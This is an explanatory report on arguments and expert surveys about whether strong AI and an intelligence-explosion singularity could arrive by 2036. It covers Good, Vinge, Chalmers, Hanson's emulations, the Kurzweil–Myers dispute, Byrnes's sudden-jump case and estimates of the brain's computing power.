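# Strong AI and a singularity within ten years: the arguments for short timelines, the expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

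## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is stated

Strong AI here means artificial intelligence that can do essentially every intellectual task as well as a capable human. A singularity is a period in which machines improve machines so quickly that progress is far faster than at any earlier time in human history. Some researchers, company heads and forecasters expect both before about 2036. Others expect strong AI in the 2050s or later, and some who expect it soon doubt that a singularity would follow quickly.

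Informed people's forecasts can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement to people using the same name for different events. But it also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is fixed.

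### Strong AI

The phrase "strong AI" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. Weak AI was the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle argued against strong AI by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. If the rules are good enough, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

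Searle's critics replied by imagining a computer that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having a man open and shut the valves by following a rule book. The pipes produce the right Chinese answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

In both stories Searle grants that the output is perfect, and a forecast of strong AI concerns only output. A machine that designs better computer chips changes the world in the same way whether or not it understands what a chip is. Strong AI, in the sense of ability, could therefore arrive even if Searle is entirely right about minds. For this reason the philosopher David Chalmers, reconstructing the case for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010), measured intelligence wholly by behaviour and set Searle's objection aside.

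Survey researchers use stricter terms. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when someone could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions leave out work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

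Strong AI is easier to achieve than HLMI. A machine counts as strong AI but not HLMI if it matches a capable engineer but costs more than her salary, or if it can do any desk job but cannot wire a house. The respondents' combined forecast put HLMI and FAOL almost seventy years apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. This gap shows how much the wording of a question can affect a forecast.

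Even the same term can be defined differently. Sarma and colleagues report that an earlier survey used HLMI for machines able to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, a much easier standard. They prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The difference between "most" and "essentially every" could amount to years, because AI is excellent in some fields and poor in others, and a forecast of strong AI has to estimate when the last serious weakness will be overcome.

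### The singularity

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

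Chalmers set out the steps as three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent beings from building what they can. The argument also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, which Chalmers concedes someone might deny.

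Good's reasoning gives an order of events but doesn't specify how long each generation takes or how large each gain is. If every new machine needed twenty years of experiments, the machines would keep improving, but too slowly for anyone to call it an explosion. If the gains halved each time, from 10 percent of the starting level to 5 and then 2.5, the machines would improve forever but never get more than 20 percent above where they began. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, but allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable. A reader can therefore accept every premise and still expect no singularity by 2036.

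A related argument, about speed, does give a timescale. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the wait for the next, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date he drew from the argument, but the sum shows how a feedback loop can fit many generations of computers into a short time if nothing slows it down.

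The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is largely responsible for the popularity of the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point beyond which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge saw four ways to reach the singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

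Writers have used "singularity" for either the mechanism that Good described or the limit on foresight that Vinge described. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's feedback loop. This report uses a meaning close to the core sense, but makes the pace explicit. Grace and colleagues put figures on that pace in the version they gave their survey respondents, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within less than five years once AI does nearly all research and development.

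### Three things called a brain model

The older argument for a near singularity, based on neuroscience, is that building a working model of the brain would lead to strong AI. People who make this argument may have any of three projects in mind.

Whole brain emulation means scanning one particular brain and simulating it. Chalmers describes a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Researchers would need to understand what the brain's parts do and how they connect, but not how the brain thinks. If it worked, the emulation would start with the skills and memories of the person whose brain was copied.

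A second project is to discover the rules by which brains learn and write them as software. The finished program would not be a copy of any particular person, and it would presumably need an upbringing, or at least a great deal of training, before it could do anything. Good had something like this in mind. He held that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered his own "subassembly" theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons work together in groups.

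Other software is only loosely inspired by the brain. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the output improves. The idea for the units came from neurons, but engineers chose the rest of the design because it worked. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes these systems fairly well, although they don't use his theory of the brain.

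Only emulation and the learning-rule program count as brain models here, because only they reproduce what a brain does. Progress on one approach is not necessarily evidence of progress on another. A better chatbot does not bring a brain scan any closer, and a complete map of a mouse's neurons would not by itself show how the mouse learns.

### A date and a gap

"A singularity within a decade" predicts both when strong AI will arrive and how soon the singularity will follow. Grace and colleagues asked about these separately, first when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and then how likely explosive progress would be two years and thirty years later. The median answers to the second question were 20 and 80 percent. These answers show that many who accept the self-improvement loop do not expect it to be quick.

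The two parts combine by multiplication:

P(singularity by 2036) = P(strong AI by 2036) × P(singularity by 2036, *given* strong AI by 2036)

Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 30 percent chance of a singularity by then too. The forecaster's overall probability of a singularity by that date is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percent. A second forecaster who is more confident of strong AI, at 90 percent, but gives a singularity only a 10 percent chance of following by the same date has a lower overall probability of 9 percent.

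The 30 percent is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else happens first. It is also an average over possible arrival dates, because the later strong AI comes, the less of the decade is left for a singularity to follow. Suppose the forecaster's 50 percent consists of 30 points for arrival by the end of 2031 and 20 points for the five years after that. If the chance of a singularity by 2036 is 40 percent after an early arrival and 15 percent after a late one, the overall chance is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.12 + 0.03, which is 15 percent again. Four-fifths of that chance comes from the cases in which strong AI arrives early.

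The formula assumes that strong AI has to come first, but Good's loop requires only one skill, designing better AI. A system could be excellent at AI research and still poor at many other tasks. If the loop could start with such a system, the product is a minimum, and the probability of reaching a singularity that way has to be added to it.

Sarma and colleagues identify three questions on which the experts disagree. The first is whether present methods will reach human level with more computing power and data, or need new ideas. The answer mostly determines the date of human-level AI. The second, the "takeoff" question, is how fast AI improves after that, which determines the gap between human-level AI and a singularity. The third is how fast new abilities spread through the economy. This directly affects neither the date nor the gap, but it enters the debate because some people will not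 say that AI has arrived until they see it in wages and output. That can take a long time. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster does not name a year. She spreads 100 percent of belief over all the years in which the event might happen, plus the chance that it never does, and this spread is a probability distribution. The median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is one way in which the invented forecaster might spread her belief about strong AI:

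| Strong AI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 6% | 25% |
| 2031 | 5% | 30% |
| 2032–2036 (4% a year) | 20% | 50% |
| 2037–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2050, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely single year in her forecast is 2029, but the median is the end of 2036, more than seven years later. The distribution has a long tail because strong AI cannot arrive before now but could be late by any amount. If she wrote a story about the most likely course of events, she would set it in 2029, and a newspaper might report that she "predicts strong AI by 2029". She gives that a 19 percent chance, so if 2030 begins without strong AI, it will not refute her forecast or surprise her much.

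The median year a survey publishes may not be any respondent's own median. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crosses 50 percent. Because a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100 percent, this method cannot represent a belief that the event may never happen. When a forecast comes from a model, the people who built the model may not fully believe it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* therefore lists the models' outputs separately from the forecasters' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include their own adjustments.

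Many forecasts are conditional even when they don't appear to be. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for full automation of labor (FAOL). A respondent who fears a major war or a worldwide ban on AI research should therefore expect HLMI later than the date she gave in the survey.

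Taking the outside view means judging a forecast by how similar forecasts have turned out and ignoring the details of its argument. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so anyone taking the outside view would start with how predictions like these have turned out. But it is hard to decide which forecasts count as similar. A forecast of strong AI by 2036 belongs with earlier forecasts of strong AI. If it rests on a measured trend, it also belongs with earlier extrapolations of computing trends, such as Moore's law, which Sarma and colleagues judge to have done reasonably well.

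## The case that a working brain model would quickly lead to strong AI and a singularity

The human brain already does everything that strong AI would have to do. People who expect neuroscience to bring about a singularity therefore reason that engineers can copy a brain, or find out how brains learn and write a program that learns the same way, rather than invent intelligence themselves. They argue that the resulting brain model would be strong AI, and that further work on it, partly by the model itself, would produce machines far more intelligent than people within years. Chalmers has carefully defended most of this argument without claiming that any of it will happen soon, and the forecasts of early dates and rapid change come from bolder writers.

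### Why a copy of the brain would be strong AI

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and such an emulation will be AI of at least human level. He concludes that people will create human-level AI unless something such as a war or a ban stops them.

Here a machine is any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the liver are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees nothing in biology or physics that sets the brain apart. It follows from physics that a computer could in principle emulate the brain, since the brain consists of microscopic processes, which a computer can simulate as closely as one likes. Although nobody plans to simulate a brain particle by particle, no known law forbids it, and scientists keep getting better at simulating living things. The last premise is close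 to true by definition, since an emulation behaves much as the person did and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

Several critics have denied that a computer could do what a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that strong AI need not run on a conventional computer. Even if Penrose is right, the brain is a physical mechanism, and engineers could build another device that uses the same quantum processes. A brain model would then still be possible, but it would take longer, because a project that had planned to use ordinary chips would have to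 start again with hardware that nobody yet knows how to design.

A non-physical mind that controls the brain would be a harder obstacle, since there might be no way to build one. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical is needed to explain human behavior.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast, because a reader can accept all three premises without knowing whether to expect a brain model in 2036 or 2136. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He also had the impression that most neuroscientists considered forecasts based on brain emulation too optimistic.

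### Getting beyond the human level

An accurate emulation of an average person would have only average intelligence, a difficulty Chalmers raises himself. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar limit, because once the copy behaves like the original, a more detailed scan doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is different, because its developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

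Chalmers answers that emulation could still speed up the search for a method that can be extended. Emulated people could work on the problem on fast hardware or in large groups. Researchers could alter the emulations to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works. But he concedes that emulation would not be enough on its own.

These improvements require very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone with better hardware could run an emulation faster. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, adds more ambitious possibilities, including extra neurons, stronger intellectual curiosity and a way to merge what several copies have learned. Adding useful neurons requires knowing how the brain uses the ones it has. A team that copied a brain without understanding it could speed up the copy immediately but might need years to make it more intelligent.

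The argument that slightly superhuman AI would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most intelligent person, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents have their best chance of refuting the argument here, since the gains might shrink with each generation, or very intelligent systems might be mediocre designers. But he also points out that the thesis has to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

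The argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers replaces it with any "self-amplifying" ability, where a system with more of the ability is proportionately better at building systems with still more. Programming might be one such ability. Scientific reasoning will also grow rapidly if it improves along with programming, but an ability with no such link, perhaps wisdom, may hardly change. The choice of brain to emulate therefore matters, because an emulated AI researcher, unlike an emulated violinist, could start working on better AI at once.

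### A workforce of copies

The economist Robin Hanson's argument requires a great many emulations but does not require them to be cleverer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing AI from scratch would be extremely hard, so that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists would learn to model the brain's small parts, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each one responds to its neighbours. They would then take one person's brain apart and record the state and connections of every part. A computer running the models of all these parts together should respond to sights and sounds as that person would.

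Hanson compares modelling a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of the small parts, and nobody would need to know how those parts together produce a thought.

Yudkowsky considers brain modelling the hardest way to build an intelligent machine. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil said he talked about it because audiences do not believe anyone can understand intelligence, and brain modelling avoids the need to. Yudkowsky replied that working without understanding is always harder, whatever audiences believe. He asks for one case in which people reverse-engineered a system by duplicating its smallest parts without knowing how its higher levels worked. Would-be inventors of flying machines gave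 them feathers and beaks, and the machines did not fly. He argues that anyone who makes real progress on such a problem soon understands it well enough to stop imitating nature so exactly.

Video game emulators come close to meeting his challenge. They let a modern computer run games made for obsolete consoles, and the people who write them need not have read the games' code. But engineers designed those consoles with a clear division between hardware and software, which brains lack. Neuroscientists also cannot yet be sure which details of a cell matter. They would probably have to check their models of cells against the behaviour of whole circuits, and would learn how the circuits work as they went. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against emulation as the first route to strong AI, but not against brain models in general. If the understanding comes early, engineers can use it to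 build something simpler. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recommends emulation partly for this reason, as a way to find nature's computational solutions and use them elsewhere.

If copying works, a copy of a trained emulation can start work immediately, whereas a human worker takes two decades or more to raise and train. Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't particularly want company. She might still agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living after repaying a loan for its hardware. Even if only a few lawyers reasoned this way, they would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. The number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them.

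In *The Age of Em*, the book that grew out of this idea, Hanson suggests that the economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year (2 to the power of 13). Change that fast would deserve the name "singularity" even if no emulation were more intelligent than a human.

Copies could also do research. Suppose that a company emulates one good AI researcher, makes 1,000 copies and runs each at 100 times human speed. Each copy gets through 100 years of work in one calendar year, so together they do

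1,000 copies × 100 years = 100,000 researcher-years of work a year.

A group of 10,000 human researchers would need ten years to do as much. The company could get the same amount of work from 100,000 copies running at ordinary speed, but in one calendar year each of those copies could build on only a year of earlier findings, while the fast copies could build on a century of them.

This calculation leaves out the cost of hardware. If cost rises in proportion to speed, the 1,000 fast copies would cost as much to run as 100,000 emulations at human speed. At a hypothetical $1 million a year for each human-speed emulation, the project would cost $100 billion a year. At $10,000 each, it would cost $1 billion a year, which many companies could afford. The first emulation might therefore change very little until computing became cheaper.

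The argument also treats research as pure thought. Hanson expected very fast emulations to be a poor investment at first, because most of the physical processes they managed would still run at a human pace. Suppose a project takes a human researcher a year, including a tenth of a year waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. At 100 times human speed, the thinking shrinks from 0.9 years to 0.009, but the waiting still takes 0.1. The project now takes 0.109 years, which is about nine times faster rather than 100. A copy could keep up its total output by working on other projects while it waited, but it could not get through that century-long chain of discoveries at 100 times human speed if every link required an experiment.

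Copies of one person also tend to think alike. Hanson saw this as an advantage in standardised work and a handicap in creative work, where a thousand copies might share the same blind spot. He also conceded that an emulation might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred years of experience, which would take only a few calendar years at 100 times human speed. And 100,000 researcher-years might not produce 100,000 times the progress of one, since discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out.

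For forecasts of a singularity by 2036, though, the main weakness in Hanson's account is its assumption that emulation would arrive before other forms of strong AI. In a talk about the book, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, a pace at which the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In the book, he expects cheap emulations within perhaps a century, well before AI would reach human level at that pace. Progress in AI over the past few years has made the pace look far too slow. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. Hanson gives good reasons to think that cheap emulations would transform the world quickly,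 but hardly any to expect them within ten years.

### Learning the brain's method

Other supporters of the neuroscience route want to find the brain's learning method rather than copy a particular person's brain. Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded the company Numenta to study the brain, believes that reverse-engineering the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is the fastest way to build intelligent machines. He says the cortex handles language and touch on the same principles. If so, discovering those principles should make many abilities possible at once. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) records his forecast that the work would be finished in "less than five years".

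Those five years ended in December 2019. By 2021 Hawkins claimed to know how intelligence works, in an interview headed *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain*. Byrnes's test for such claims is that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does, from seeing to inventing new sciences. There are dozens of theories that contradict one another, and people have written only toy programs from them.

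Hawkins supports only half of the argument. In a talk described on a Siemens blog, he said that intelligent machines would not evolve on their own or replicate themselves. He may be right, but a singularity doesn't require machines to do either, because a company could ask its machines to design better ones and then build those itself.

### Kurzweil's dates and the dispute over the genome

In an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that models of a couple of dozen brain regions already existed. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models by the mid-2020s. His book *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year, predicted human-level AI by 2030, according to Chalmers.

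After Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, the press reported that he had promised a reverse-engineered brain within ten years. Kurzweil said that he had predicted two decades, and only for reverse-engineering the brain's basic principles of operation. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) also gives 2030 as the date he had previously predicted.

The talk set off a public argument between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers, mostly about Kurzweil's estimate of how much information in the genome describes the brain. The human genome has three billion base pairs, which hold six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. This is equivalent to about a million lines of code, fewer than large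 commercial programs contain.

Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, answered that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein active in the brain. Kurzweil's scheme would count its 184 amino acids as about 12 bytes, but biologists could learn what it does only by experiment, because its effects depend on several other proteins. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although at the end of that year the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's folded shape, which he had called an essential first step.

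Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome's size to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain's structure is highly repetitive, with one small module occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information went into all the software that runs on it, and a perfect emulator of the chip would not include any games.

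Kurzweil was right that nobody has to write a mind line by line, and Myers was right that a short description of a mind is useless without the process that develops it into one. Today's neural networks illustrate both points. Developers run a modest amount of training code on an enormous amount of text, and get billions of connection strengths that no one could have worked out from the code alone. The comparison with games is a problem for a program that has only the brain's learning rules, but less of one for emulation, which would also copy an adult's skills and memories.

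Myers raised a stronger objection to the date. He complained that Kurzweil relied on exponential growth without saying how much neuroscientists already knew, how much they needed to know, or how to measure either. The date depends heavily on these amounts. If understanding of the brain doubles every two years, scientists who now have 1 percent of what they need will have all of it in about 13 years, but they will need about 33 years if they have only a thousandth of 1 percent. Kurzweil's figures for scanners measured how well people could see the brain, not how much of it they understood.

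More money might shorten the wait. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel titled a book of essays *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*. The title describes what a determined and well-funded effort could achieve, without predicting that anyone will make one. The claim doesn't depend on neuroscience, since Goertzel's own designs combine several AI methods without modelling the brain closely. It is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the world has not tried hard enough. It also assumes that money is what's missing. Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex learns, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who promised a simulated human brain within ten years, won very large public funding but did not produce one.

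### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case that a brain model would lead to superintelligence almost at once. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira introduces him as a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has spent five years studying neuroscience. Byrnes hopes researchers will keep failing to find the brain's method until someone knows how to make the resulting AI safe.

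Byrnes believes there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and his evidence is the human brain. Most of the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks run one general learning method. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

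In his view, large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) lack this core and will never acquire it. He doubts they could ever found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects a program that uses the brain's method to be able to do such things after training on about one gaming graphics card, or on a handful of more powerful chips if its developers are in a hurry.

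Byrnes expects the jump to be sudden because of how he thinks such a program would learn. Language models gain most of their ability by imitating human writing, so they became useful long before they could match an expert. A brain-like program would have to work things out for itself, which Byrnes compares to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Until the program had nearly every component of human intelligence, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it. Once it had them all, developers could take it past the human level by making it larger and faster. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

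Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two calendar years. By his reading, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which language models lead to superintelligence. His argument does not depend on Good's feedback loop, because he thinks that by the time a brain-like AI can do excellent AI research, it can do nearly everything else too. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a very short period.

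How much warning there would be before strong AI depends on whether a nearly complete brain model is useful. Hanson also expected nearly complete models to fail, and thought that an emulation with faults in, say, the hormones that regulate emotion would probably go mad. If he and Byrnes are right, there will be little warning before the first success, and the absence of useful brain models today is only weak evidence that success is far away. But part of the brain's method could be valuable without the rest. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns so much from so few examples, AI companies would add the method to their existing systems within months, and progress towards a brain model would be visible as steady improvement in AI.

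In a long reply beneath Byrnes's essay, a critic predicts that developers would combine early, inefficient versions of the brain's method with language models and imitation of human work, and run them in huge data centres. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a far larger cluster to automate much of AI research. The critic also doubts that a simple core is quick to find or perfect. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research. The comparison with Go also supports a rapid jump less than it seems to. The critic estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's took 30 to 300 times more computing, and earlier Go programs spent years within the human range.

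Byrnes replies that a slow transition needs a bottleneck that lets a brain-like program do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. The critic suggests inefficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times more computing than a brain does and could take years to improve. This seems at least as likely as Byrnes's account, because most technologies are expensive and work badly at first. But the transition would then take several years instead of months, which would still be very fast.

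Another objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He says that billions of dollars might have produced a proof by then, but not necessarily, and that many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. Language models might also discover the brain's learning method themselves, but Byrnes expects them to help only in the way that search engines and software libraries already do.

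Byrnes puts the new kind of AI "probably 5–25 years" from mid-2025, or between 2030 and 2050. If he spread his belief evenly over that range, about a third of it would fall before the end of 2036. On that assumption, he thinks a program with the brain's learning method will probably arrive after 2036, though he is nearly certain that a singularity would follow quickly once such a program began to do impressive work.

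## Dates drawn from the computing power of the brain

Some forecasters have tried to date strong AI by estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain, then working out when a computer that fast will be affordable. They expect strong AI at about that time. This method doesn't require a brain model or any theory of how the brain works.

The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the computers AI researchers then used, which did about a million operations a second, were too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were too slow. Researchers' machines got cheaper but hardly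 any faster until about 1990. As they then got faster, robots began to do things they could not do before, such as driving long distances. If progress in AI depends on computing power in this way, trends in computer prices can be used to predict roughly when AI will reach a given level.

### Estimating the brain's operations per second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four numbers:

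10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He counted one operation for each bit and rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already imitate. The retina, at the back of the eye, sends the brain about a million signals that report edges and movement, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

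1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. This scaling is shaky, since in the 1980s Moravec had scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

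Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares several methods of estimation and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, since it also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Carlsmith also found that the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina could therefore imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

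In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith sets out the calculation he relied on most, which is similar to Bostrom's. He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom's figure is high largely because he assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second. With a rate of once a second, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

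Within this range, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He is estimating what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that that number of bricks can span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

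### How the dates turned out

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The top speed had to double about 17 times to reach 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which would take until 2015 at one doubling a year and until 2024 at one every 18 months. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ was about six doublings away, and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008.

Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. Bostrom's software forecast was "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to use them in a computer, and it was wrong. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

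Moravec's best-known date is 2010. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists it as his 1988 prediction for AGI, but the passage usually cited for it, in his book *Mind Children*, is about hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and cheap computers to follow by about 2030. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. His supercomputer forecast was therefore several years too cautious, although 2010 was plainly wrong as a date for strong AI.

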